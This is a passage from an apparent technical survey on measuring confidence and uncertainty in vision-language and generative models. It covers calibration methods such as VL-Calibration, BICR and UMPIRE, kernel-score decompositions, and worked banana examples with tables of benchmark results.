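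Errors hardly spread in these biographies. A false fact made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect beyond that. The researchers also put errors into the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. This lowered the share of true facts in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the share in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the added errors. Text length alone also had little effect on accuracy. A section about a person's career was about equally accurate after 100 or 400 words on their early life.

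Zhao and colleagues argue instead that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The share of true facts was 2 to 3 percentage points lower when they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life than when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts. A model translating DNA can't run out of facts in this way, and it can't leave out a difficult letter.

These results come from one model, and the added errors were a mild test. The example changes an actor's date of birth, which has little bearing on his films. In advice, later statements can depend much more on the opening. If a model misidentifies an illness in its first sentence, every recommendation that follows may fit the diagnosis and still be wrong. SALT's logic task is closer to this because some answers depend on earlier ones, but the experiment with edited text used only DNA.

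Amit and colleagues found that the ranking of confidence scores on SALT also carried over unevenly to two other benchmarks. With whole lines as the units, the rank correlation between SALT and AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement was weak on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Neither benchmark contains essays or advice, where several wordings can be right and the sum of log probabilities may not be the best confidence score.

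## Confidence in answers about images

A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then reads these visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. In LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the encoder divides each view of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches per view.

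This design does not force the answer to depend on the image. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some parts of these models give text up to five times as much weight as visual tokens. It also cites evidence that answer probabilities can stay nearly the same when a blank image replaces the real one.

A token probability in an answer about an image reflects a mix of what the image shows, what follows from it, and what usually comes next in text. Researchers call the last of these the language prior.

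Suppose a user uploads a dim photograph of a green banana and asks whether it is ready to eat. The model replies, "The banana is yellow, so it is ready to eat." In the invented numbers below, text alone makes "yellow" very likely, while the photograph favours green over yellow by 3 to 1. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the model's probabilities.

| Colour | Probability from text alone | Weight from the photograph | Product | Model's probability |
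|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.776 |
| green | 0.08 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.207 |
| brown | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.017 |

The model writes "yellow" with a probability of 0.776, although the photograph points to green. The photograph would have to favour green by more than 11 to 1 (0.90 / 0.08) to change the answer. After writing "yellow", the model might give "ready" a probability of 0.97. This is a sound inference from "yellow", because yellow bananas are usually ready to eat, but the colour is wrong.

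Real models don't multiply two separate numbers like this, but the example shows why the earlier methods don't solve the problem. About eight of ten sampled answers would be "yellow", so semantic confidence would be high too.

### Token confidence in captions

In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use token probabilities for images. They gave OFA, a captioning model, an image and a proposed caption, and read off the probability of each caption token given the image and the preceding words. The caption's score was the average or minimum of these probabilities, excluding the end-of-sentence token. For a test of verbs, they used only the probabilities of particular words.

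The hardest test was Winoground, which has 400 items. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The text score requires picking the right caption for each image, the image score requires picking the right image for each caption, and the group score requires both. The table compares token confidence with OFA's matching score, which is a single number for the whole caption.

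| Method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | 30.75% | 10.25% | 7.25% |
| Token confidence | 29.25% | 27.00% | 17.50% |
| Random choice | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |

Token confidence achieved the highest image score reported at the time, but it beat random choice by less than one standard error (2.2 points with 400 items). The matching score had performed much worse than chance.

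Language priors may explain why token confidence raised the image score but lowered the text score. The image score compares the same caption on two images, so any preference the model has for its wording cancels out. The text score compares two captions on one image, so the more common phrase has an advantage regardless of the image. Two smaller versions of OFA had the same pattern.

Results were stronger on a test of verbs, where accuracy rose from 81.2% to 89.5%. Petryk and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether each word in a caption was right, then used it to choose among OFA's candidate captions. The system started with the most probable caption and rejected it if the confidence in any object word fell below a threshold. This reduced the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 2.0% to 1.4%.

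The training labels for that network came from human captions. If people had continued "a dog" with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", those words counted as correct. "Resting" counted as wrong because nobody had used it, so some labels reflected differences in wording rather than errors about the image.

### Confidence that the model states

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalised confidence in vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the ECE for five of these models on expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro), factual questions (Visual SimpleQA) and competition maths (MathVision). IsoBench presents the same content as a picture or as text, for example as a graph or its equation.

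| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision | IsoBench, picture | IsoBench, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.535 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.580 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Most models were overconfident, and most were worse calibrated with pictures than with text. On the maths part of IsoBench, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. Lower accuracy with pictures could explain much of this gap.

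Xuan and colleagues attribute the good results of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images during reasoning. On MathVision, o3's higher accuracy (56%, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1) can account for less than a third of the 0.42 difference in ECE between the two models. But o3 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, so other features of their training could be responsible. Their calibration also got worse when the researchers put the question inside the image instead of giving it as text.

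A model can state a confidence for each object in a description instead of one percentage for the whole, as Yunpu Zhao and colleagues do in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025). Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Instinct vs. Reflection* that this approach needs several sampling passes and extra information. Scoring objects also leaves open how to treat their properties, since a model can be rightly certain that a photograph contains a banana and still get its colour wrong.

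### Separate confidences for perception and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to give two ratings. The model describes the image, reasons about it and answers, then rates its description and its reasoning from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, which the method combines using the harmonic mean:

Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

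If the model rated its description of the banana at 0.3 and its reasoning at 0.97, their harmonic mean, Φ, would be 0.46. The arithmetic mean would be 0.64, which is too high for an answer that depends on a doubtful colour. The probability that both steps are right is instead the product vr, where v is the chance that the description is right and r is the chance that the reasoning is right given a correct description. This product is never larger than the harmonic mean, and here it is 0.29. In the paper's tests, the harmonic mean gave a lower ECE (0.098) than the geometric mean (0.107), the minimum (0.121) or the arithmetic mean (0.145), but the comparison did not include the product.

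Training the visual rating is difficult because the data have no labels for whether a description is right. Xiao and colleagues construct a substitute from two measurements, both averaged over the tokens of the description:

- D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the original image and with 80% of its patches hidden. It is zero if hiding the patches changes nothing.
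- H, the entropy of the next-token probabilities with the original image.

The visual certainty score is

S = ln(D + ε) − ln(H + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is high when the image strongly affects the description and the model has little doubt about which words to write. The next table applies the formula to the colour word alone. It assumes that hiding the patches leaves only the probabilities from text, and that a clear photograph favours the right colour by 500 to 1.

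| Photograph | Model's answer | Probability | D | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana, dim | yellow | 0.776 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −2.0 |
| Green banana, clear | green | 0.978 | 2.36 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| Yellow banana, clear | yellow | 0.9998 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 3.9 |

The divergence alone hardly distinguishes the wrong answer in the top row from the right one in the bottom row, because text already made "yellow" likely in both cases. Entropy does distinguish them, but neither measurement detects a confident misreading. For example, a green banana under a yellow lamp could produce the same numbers as the yellow banana.

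Before using S in training, the method standardises it within each batch of examples and applies a sigmoid, which gives a target s between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − 2(Φ − c)² − 0.4(v − s)²

As with the standardised scores in SALT, the targets average about 0.5 even if most descriptions are right, so the visual rating is trained only to show which descriptions are more doubtful than others. The term with Φ ties the combined confidence to accuracy.

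The method also adjusts the training signal for individual tokens. When an answer earns a below-average reward, the penalty rises by up to 10% for description tokens with low visual certainty and falls by up to 10% for those with high visual certainty.

The researchers trained their models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks, mostly in maths, science and logic. The table shows averages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The baseline is the strongest existing method they reimplemented. For the smaller model, this was RLCR, a similar reinforcement-learning method with a single confidence score.

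| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Untrained, stated confidence | 0.516 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Strongest baseline | 0.704 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Untrained, stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Strongest baseline | 0.731 | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.071 | 0.764 |

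The method also worked on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model (ECE 0.082, AUROC 0.767) and on InternVL3.5-4B (ECE 0.103, AUROC 0.701). The gains were uneven across benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, almost the same as the baseline's 0.340.

Asking for two ratings wasn't enough to produce these gains, since splitting RLCR's confidence in two without adding a visual target lowered the ECE only from 0.167 to 0.164. Using entropy alone as the target lowered it to 0.119, and using entropy and divergence together lowered it to 0.121. Combining them mainly improved ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751. Adjusting the token penalties accounted for the remaining improvement.

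Xiao and colleagues tested whether confidence depends on the image by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of maths problems, and leaving the text unchanged.

| Method | Average confidence with images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is good evidence that the trained model lowers its confidence when visual information is missing, but weaker evidence that it does so when it misreads an image. In a manual review of 1,000 responses, the most common cause of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.40 was a confident description of something that wasn't in the image. The visual certainty score was also an imperfect guide to whether an image description was right, with an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro.

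### Training with a black image

Khanmohammadi and colleagues leave the vision-language model unchanged and train a separate probe to predict whether its answer will be right. Their method, BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking), works as follows:

1. Give the model an image and a question, and record its internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything.
2. Repeat this with a black image of the same size.
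3. Have the probe turn each set of activations into a confidence, p_real for the real image and p_blank for the black one.
4. Train the probe using labels that mark the model's actual answers right or wrong.

The training loss has three parts:

L = log loss + β · Brier score + λ · ranking loss

The log loss and Brier score compare p_real with the labels. The ranking loss is the average of max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank)) over questions the model answered correctly. With a margin γ of 0.2, a p_real of 0.8 and a p_blank of 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1. If p_blank is 0.5 instead, the penalty is zero. An automatic search chooses β, λ and γ.

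If the model calls a yellow banana yellow, the ranking loss trains the probe to be less confident with a black image than with the real one, even though the model might still have said yellow. If it calls a green banana yellow, the ranking loss doesn't apply because the answer is wrong, but the other two loss terms lower the probe's confidence. After training, the probe needs only the activations from the real image. It doesn't measure the effect of removing that image, so it relies on patterns learned from the training questions.

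The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday scenes. They tested it on 30,514 questions from GQA and other sources, including medical images, financial charts and MMMU-Pro. The table gives averages over five open models with 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.380 | 0.398 | 0.557 |
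| Model rates its own answer | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.656 |
| InternalInspector (larger probe) | 0.083 | 0.199 | 0.749 |
| P(I Know) (similar probe, log loss only) | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.766 |
| BICR | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.786 |

Most of the advantage over prompting comes from using a trained probe. The black images add about 2 or 3 points of AUROC. BICR's AUROC was 2.1 points higher than that of P(I Know), and removing the ranking loss from BICR lowered its AUROC by 3.3 points. BICR had the best AUROC for all five models but the best ECE for only three. For Gemma 3 27B, its ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.043 for InternalInspector.

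A separate experiment resembles the banana example. The researchers replaced each image with a random photograph and kept the questions for which the model's most probable first token didn't change. These were 30% of the questions for Gemma and 63% for DeepSeek-VL2. An answer that doesn't depend on the image is often right, just as "yellow" is right for most bananas. For Qwen3-VL 8B, accuracy was 73.5% on these questions and 65.9% on the others, so a good confidence score shouldn't be low for all of them.

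The next table shows the average confidence for only the failures within this group, where the answer was wrong and its first token had a probability above 0.8. Lower is better because every answer is wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | BICR | P(I Know) | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2,299 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 1,121 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 3,346 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
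| Gemma 3 27B | 2,308 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 4,108 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

BICR assigned lower confidence than P(I Know) in every case, but its average confidence in these errors was still 0.44 to 0.71, so many of them would pass a threshold of 0.5.

BICR can't reliably detect when a model uses an image but misreads it, because the activations still differ from those for a black image, as they should whenever the model uses the image. It also requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies don't provide for closed models. The probe runs before the model writes, so it gives one number for the whole answer and can't identify which word is wrong.

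### Combining token and stated confidence

*Instinct vs. Reflection* needs only token probabilities and text, so it can work with commercial models that return both. Dang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about images. For the model's chosen option, p is the token probability, rescaled so that the options add up to 1, and s is the probability the model states in words. A third signal measures their agreement:

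k = exp(−(p − s)² / τ)

where τ sets how quickly agreement falls as the two probabilities move apart. If p = 0.78, s = 0.95 and τ = 0.1, then k = 0.75. A stated confidence of 0.30 would reduce k to 0.10.

The method converts p, s and k to log-odds and adds two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities are: the gap between the top two options and the negative of the entropy. A logistic regression, fitted to labelled examples, combines these five inputs into the probability that the answer is right. Its weights can't be negative, so raising any input can't lower the result. A final shift makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

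The positive weight on agreement is questionable. If the token probability and the stated confidence are both 0.3, they agree perfectly, so k is 1. Agreement then raises the combined confidence, even though both signals suggest that the answer is probably wrong.

The study covers seven models and six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. MMBench tests general abilities, and MMStar is a harder test.

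| Model and benchmark | ECE: token | Stated | Combined | AUROC: token | Stated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMStar | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.071 | 0.704 | 0.645 | 0.729 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 0.514 | 0.419 | 0.024 | 0.503 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.904 | 0.459 | 0.904 |
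| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 0.355 | 0.477 | 0.106 | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.721 |

Combining the signals greatly reduced the ECE but did little to improve ranking. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the ECE fell to 0.024, but the AUROC was 0.10 lower than for stated confidence alone. As with the temporal-logic method, much of the improvement in ECE may come from fitting to labelled examples, so a logistic regression fitted to p alone would be a fairer baseline. The final shift also relies on accuracy being the same on new questions as on the labelled ones.

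GPT-4o's results on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, look unreliable. Its token confidence had an ECE of 0.549, and the precision–recall figures in the same row imply that its most probable option was right only about 21% of the time, compared with about 79% for the much smaller InternVL2.5-4B. An accuracy of 21% is close to guessing among four options. Dang and colleagues attribute the high ECE to the difficulty of the task, but an error in matching tokens to options seems more likely.

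The method never changes or removes the image, so it cannot directly detect a language prior. If the model gives the wrong colour, "yellow", a token probability of 0.78 and states a confidence of 95%, the two signals largely agree despite the error.

### Short answers and long descriptions

These tests provide little evidence about long descriptions. *Instinct vs. Reflection* requires a single option label. BICR's test calls for brief answers of at most 64 tokens, and only 60 of its questions (0.2%) are open-ended. VL-Calibration has the model write a description and a chain of reasoning, but the benchmarks grade the final answer. None of the three papers breaks down its main results by answer length, so the averages could hide a link between length and confidence.

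VL-Calibration's visual score averages over tokens, so it does not automatically penalise longer answers. However, averaging also dilutes the effect of a single wrong word, as it does in length-normalised probability. Suppose a description has 50 tokens, and 49 of them have D = 0.5 and H = 0.1. If the remaining token also has these values, S is 1.61. If it is the wrong "yellow" from the dim photograph, S falls only to 1.50. Weighting the important words more heavily or scoring each claim separately would make the error easier to find.

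Long descriptions may also depend more on language priors. Once the model has written "yellow", that word makes "ripe" and "sweet" more likely, whatever the photograph shows. To measure this, researchers could ask for 50-word and 200-word descriptions of the same images and label each claim as right or wrong. They could also hide the image before each claim, while keeping the text already written, to see whether the image's influence fades as the description gets longer. Comparing claims at the same position in descriptions with and without earlier mistakes would separate the effect of length from the effect of those mistakes.

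## Uncertainty over sampled images, audio and multimodal answers

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers with a model that tests whether one text implies another. The test works only on text, so it can't group images or sounds. One could caption each image and compare the captions, but a caption leaves out most of what an image shows. A strict test that requires implication in both directions would also fail, as it does for long answers, because any two pictures of a banana on a table each have details the other lacks.

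The probability of an image is weak evidence of whether it matches its prompt. Raising the brightness of a photograph by one level changes every pixel but leaves the scene the same. Turning a yellow banana green may change only a tenth of the pixels, yet it can make the picture wrong. Some models generate an image as a sequence of tokens, but the product of a thousand token probabilities is usually tiny whether or not the picture fits the prompt. The length-normalised probability mostly reflects how predictable the textures are, so a plain grey wall could score higher than a leafy tree even if the user asked for the tree.

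The usual fix is to convert each sampled output into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. Outputs with similar content should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the embeddings are widely spread, the model is probably uncertain.

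### UMPIRE step by step

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combine this spread with the model's own probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the question, usually at temperature 1.
2. Take the model's last-layer activations at the end of each answer as its embedding, and scale the embedding to length 1.
3. Stretch each embedding by a factor of e^(α(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the sequence probability of answer i. Less probable answers get longer arrows.
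4. Compute the volume that the arrows span, take its logarithm and divide by k.

As a formula, the uncertainty is

V = (1/2k) ln det[C(ΦΦᵀ + εI)C]

The matrix Φ has one embedding per row, so ΦΦᵀ is a table of cosine similarities. C holds the stretching factors on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when two answers are identical. The formula splits into two parts:

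V = U + αQ, with U = (1/2k) ln det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) and Q = (1/k) Σ_i (1 − p_i)

U is the log volume before stretching, and Q is the average doubt about the sampled answers. Lau and colleagues use unlabelled questions to choose an α that makes the two parts contribute about equally.

With two answers, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If their cosine similarity is s, then U = ¼ ln[(1 + ε)² − s²]. The table applies this formula to invented answers about the colour of a banana, with α = 1 and ε = 0.001.

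| Sampled answers | Similarity | Probabilities | U | Q | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, yellow | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | −1.55 | 0.20 | −1.35 |
| yellow, golden | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| yellow, green | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Q is the same in the last two rows, so only U distinguishes "green", a competing answer, from "golden", a near-synonym. The value of U in the first row depends heavily on ε and would be −4.43 with ε = 10⁻⁸. Identical samples are common when answers are one word long, so U may partly measure how many different answers the model gave.

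Q estimates the quadratic entropy of the model's answers, 1 − Σ_y P(y | x)², which is the chance that two independent samples have different wordings. This equals one minus the tail thinness of Flores and colleagues, so it also doesn't distinguish paraphrases from answers with different meanings. Grouping wordings by meaning can't raise quadratic entropy, so a low Q still rules out several different meanings that each have substantial probability.

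### Results for images, speech and video

Lau and colleagues tested short text answers to questions about images, speech and video, using a different open model for each medium. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and graded a separate low-temperature answer by exact match. EigenScore, an earlier method, measures the volume of the sampled answers' embeddings without using probabilities.

| Questions about | AUROC: UMPIRE | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | ECE: UMPIRE | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
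|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (mean of five datasets) | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.781 | 0.057 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
| Speech (SLUE) | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.224 |
| Speech (Spoken SQuAD) | 0.797 | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| Video (Video-MME) | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.719 | 0.126 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

UMPIRE ranked answers best in all four rows, but its embedding term, U, contributed little to this. Averaged over the eight datasets, the AUROC was 0.813 for Q alone, 0.797 for U alone and 0.812 for the two combined. Adding U mainly improved calibration, lowering the average ECE from 0.071 to 0.062, although Q alone had the lower ECE on three datasets.

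The large differences in ECE are mostly differences of scale. To read each score as a probability of error, the researchers set the lowest value in a small unlabelled sample to 0 and the highest to 1. This works only if the sample includes questions the model almost always gets right and others it almost always gets wrong. They also tried Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to labelled examples. When they used 20% of the image questions for this fit, the average ECE was 0.029 for UMPIRE, 0.036 for semantic entropy and 0.049 for EigenScore.

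The method works nearly as well with five sampled answers as with 50. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the AUROC was 0.849 with two answers, 0.867 with five and 0.876 with 50. The time per question rose from 0.56 to 8.4 seconds. The best score based on a single answer had an AUROC of only 0.633.

Lau and colleagues also checked whether UMPIRE uses the image. They kept the sampled answers but recomputed the scores with a noisy image, a black image or no image. UMPIRE's performance fell, while EigenScore's hardly changed. UMPIRE therefore uses the image through the answer probabilities, but it can still miss a confident misreading of the image. The researchers do not aim to detect errors that the model repeats in every sample.

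Their examples show why U and Q can conflict. For a question about a number, the model wrongly answered "10", and its samples included "6", "7" and "8". U was low because these digits have similar embeddings, but the probabilities indicated uncertainty. For a "No Littering" sign, the model gave the wrong answer "Parking" a high probability, and only the spread among samples such as "Traffic" and "Dump" indicated that the answer was unreliable.

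For closed models, a smaller open model can process the sampled answers and supply embeddings and probabilities. Lau and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-13B as the target, so they could compare the results with its own scores. They found that embeddings transferred well between models but probabilities did not. With six substitutes, the AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.875, against 0.876 for the target itself. Calibration worsened more, with the ECE rising from 0.026 to as much as 0.206, though Platt scaling reduced it to 0.052 or less.

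### Tests of length normalisation

UMPIRE can replace p_i with the length-normalised probability. On the five sets of image questions, this changed the AUROC by at most 0.010, in either direction. The ECE rose from 0.038 to 0.062 on VQAv2 and fell from 0.042 to 0.019 on AdVQA, a set of questions written to make models answer incorrectly. The prompt asked for a word or a phrase, so the answers were short and left little to normalise.

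Long answers, by contrast, have sequence probabilities so close to zero that Q is almost exactly 1 for every question, and only U can distinguish between questions. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the probabilities of long answers, although Q then no longer estimates quadratic entropy.

They tested the normalised version on Qwen3-VL-8B in its reasoning mode, whose responses averaged 1,740 tokens.

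| Method | MathVista: AUROC | ECE | MMMU, computer science: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE, normalised | 0.745 | 0.058 | 0.740 | 0.061 |
| EigenScore | 0.724 | 0.077 | 0.725 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy, normalised | 0.719 | 0.146 | 0.659 | 0.232 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.702 | 0.061 | 0.665 | 0.140 |

Normalised UMPIRE did best on both sets, but the test omits UMPIRE with raw probabilities, so it doesn't show how much normalising helped. The lead over EigenScore, which resembles U, suggests that the normalised Q adds some information. This Q is probably a coarse measure, because averaging over so many tokens hides a single doubtful token.

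### Generated images and sounds

The same formula applies when the output is an image or a sound. Lau and colleagues gave 500 photo captions to two models that generate images, AnyGPT and NExT-GPT, and sampled ten outputs for each. They also had NExT-GPT generate sounds from captions. They graded the outputs with CLIP, which embeds images and text in one space, and CLAP, its equivalent for audio. A high grade means the output's embedding is close to the caption's.

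The table shows how strongly each uncertainty score correlated with low grades. PUNC, a method designed for image generation, captions the generated image and compares the caption with the prompt.

| Output | UMPIRE | EigenScore | Length-normalised entropy | PUNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AnyGPT | 0.815 | 0.330 | 0.166 | 0.440 |
| Images, NExT-GPT | 0.692 | 0.616 | 0.365 | 0.453 |
| Sounds, NExT-GPT | 0.759 | 0.504 | 0.741 | – |

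The lead for images is large, but the result for sounds is within the variation the researchers report. These correlations probably overstate how well UMPIRE judges a single image. Lau and colleagues say they computed them much as they did for questions, where they first grouped examples into bins. For questions about images, UMPIRE's average correlation with error was 0.91 over bins and 0.49 over individual answers.

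CLIP grades the whole image with one number, so a wrong colour may barely change the grade. The test shows that UMPIRE predicts CLIP's grade, but not that it predicts whether a person would accept the image.

### Kernel scores as a general theory of spread

Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, explain what spread can and can't reveal. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two outputs. Let ‖P‖² be the average similarity between two independent outputs from a model P. Kernel entropy is −‖P‖², so it is higher when the outputs differ more. The kernel score grades the model against a real example y, and lower is better:

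S(P, y) = ‖P‖² − 2 · (average similarity between the model's outputs and y)

If the kernel is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, adding 1 to the kernel entropy gives the quadratic entropy in UMPIRE, and adding 1 to the kernel score gives a Brier score. A kernel on embeddings counts similar outputs as partial matches.

Suppose developers train the same kind of model many times, with different data or starting values. Let P̄ be the average of the resulting models and R the distribution of real examples. The expected score then has three parts:

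expected score = −‖R‖² (noise) + ‖P̄ − R‖² (bias) + variance between the trained models

Noise is the variety in the real examples. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the models, and variance is how much the models differ from each other. The example below assumes that half of all bananas are yellow and half are green, and uses a kernel that is 1 when two pictures show the same colour and 0 otherwise.

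| Trained models | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected score | Kernel entropy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each draws both colours equally often | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half draw only yellow, half only green | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| All draw only yellow | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The perfect model in the first row has the most spread, so a user who treated spread as a warning would trust the two faulty cases more. Comparing several models would expose the fault in the second row, but not the one in the third.

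Gruber and Buettner's experiments show all these patterns. They trained 20 diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, on different sets of handwritten digits. Across the ten digits, one model's kernel entropy correlated at about 0.95 with its kernel score. It was a much weaker guide to the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is the score without the noise term. The variance between models tracked that discrepancy closely. A single model's kernel entropy therefore seems to have measured mainly how much each digit naturally varies, while the variance between models measured how far they were from the true distribution.

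When the researchers cut the zeros to about 1% of the training images, the models stopped reproducing the full variety of zeros. The bias rose but the variance kept falling, as in the third row of the table. For a speech generator, kernel entropy had a strong negative correlation with error, because the model produced too little variety for the sentences it had learned badly. On two sets of text questions, kernel entropy with text embeddings beat semantic entropy in almost all cases. Anyone who wants to use spread as a warning has to check first, for each task, whether it rises or falls with error.

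Averaging models reduces the variance only if they make different errors. For an average of n models, it is

(1/n) · variance + ((n − 1)/n) · covariance

For digit models saved at different points in training, the variance was 0.0052 and the covariance 0.0049. Averaging ten of them would improve the expected score by only 0.0003.

### Variety, ambiguity and failure

A text-to-image prompt usually leaves many details open. Suppose a model draws five red apples, three green and two yellow. All ten are right if the prompt was "an apple", but seven are wrong if it was "a green apple", even though the mix of colours is the same. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) use the colour of an apple as an example of variety that a good model should produce, and treat uniform output as a fault.

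Uncertainty about what the user meant is a separate problem. Ten pictures for the prompt "a bat" might include five animals and five pieces of sports equipment. Each picture fits the prompt, but half are useless to the user, and the best response may be to ask which meaning was intended. *MAR-MAER* (2026) gives an image generator a hidden variable that represents the intended reading of the prompt, and sampling it produces different readings. One could also hold this variable fixed and sample the rest of the image, which would separate variation among images of the same reading from uncertainty about which reading is correct.

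Two measures of diversity take the prompt into account. Ospanov and Jalali (2024), in *Scendi Score*, split the variation among CLIP embeddings of images into a part related to the text and a remainder that comes from the model. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) makes a similar separation and tests it on pictures of animals and fruits, with prompts that either named the type or left it open. Both measures stop a varied set of prompts from making a model look more diverse than it is, but they don't show whether the remaining variety is harmless.

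*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) lists vague prompts, randomness in the physical world and limited training data among the sources of uncertainty in generated video. Better training could reduce only the last. *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art* (2026) studied models that animate a painting from a caption without seeing the painting. Different random seeds led to different but defensible readings, and the resulting uncertainty did not indicate how faithful a video was to the painting.

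Judging an image against its prompt avoids this confusion, because details that the prompt leaves open don't count as errors. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a calibrator to predict whether a response is right, which for images means whether the image accurately depicts the prompt. The test used 3,750 samples from five text-to-image models, with human labels for 27 kinds of failure. Without any training on images, the calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.736. When it was trained on four of the models and tested on the fifth, with each model left out in turn, it averaged 0.953. That is a strong result for image models it wasn't trained on, but the test didn't hold out whole kinds of failure from training, so an unfamiliar kind could be harder to detect.

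The spread between samples is a better sign of error when the input allows few correct outputs. In *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns an ordinary CT scan of the aorta into one that looks as if the patient had received a contrast dye. Each patient has only one true anatomy, so even pixel-level variation can signal an error. The model also outlines the channel that blood flows through, and the researchers graded each image by comparing this outline with the real one.

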